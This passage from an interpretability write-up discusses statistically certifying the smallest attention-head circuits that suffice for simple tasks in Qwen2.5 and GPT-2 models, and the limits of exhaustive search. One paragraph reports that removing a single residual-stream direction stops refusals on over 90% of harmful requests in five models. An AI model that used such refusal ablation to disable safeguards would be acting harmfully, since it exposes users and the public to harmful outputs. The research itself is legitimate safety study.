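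All of these tasks are simple. Each answer is a single token, the models are right at least 98% of the time, and an intervention only has to make the model rank one given answer above another. The circuit sizes also leave out most of the processing of the question. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", for example, earlier layers may retrieve "Paris", and the two or three certified heads may only move it to the last token.

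### Proving that one task needs more than another

Qwen2.5-1.5B needs exactly two heads for capitals and exactly three for multiple choice. This is stronger evidence of a difference than comparing two search results, because He and colleagues ruled out every smaller set for multiple choice. The comparison rests on three certificates with a 5% error limit each, so the chance that it is wrong is at most 15%. However, the difference is only one head, and the 0.5B model needs three for both tasks. The prompts also differ in length and content, so the extra head is not evidence about complexity.

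The same method could compare easier and harder versions of one task, such as following one assignment or four. It requires only a series of successes and failures, so it can also test candidates other than attention heads. In five models that refuse most harmful requests, He and colleagues used 120 to 200 interventions to certify that removing a single direction from the residual stream stops refusals on more than 90% of those requests.

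Proving that the harder version needs more units would still require ruling out all smaller sets. This is feasible for sets of two or three heads. But GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, which form 528 million pairs, and most published edge circuits contain hundreds or thousands of edges. At that scale, researchers can verify that a particular circuit is enough for the harder task, but they cannot prove, by testing sets one at a time, that no circuit as small as the easier task's would also be enough.
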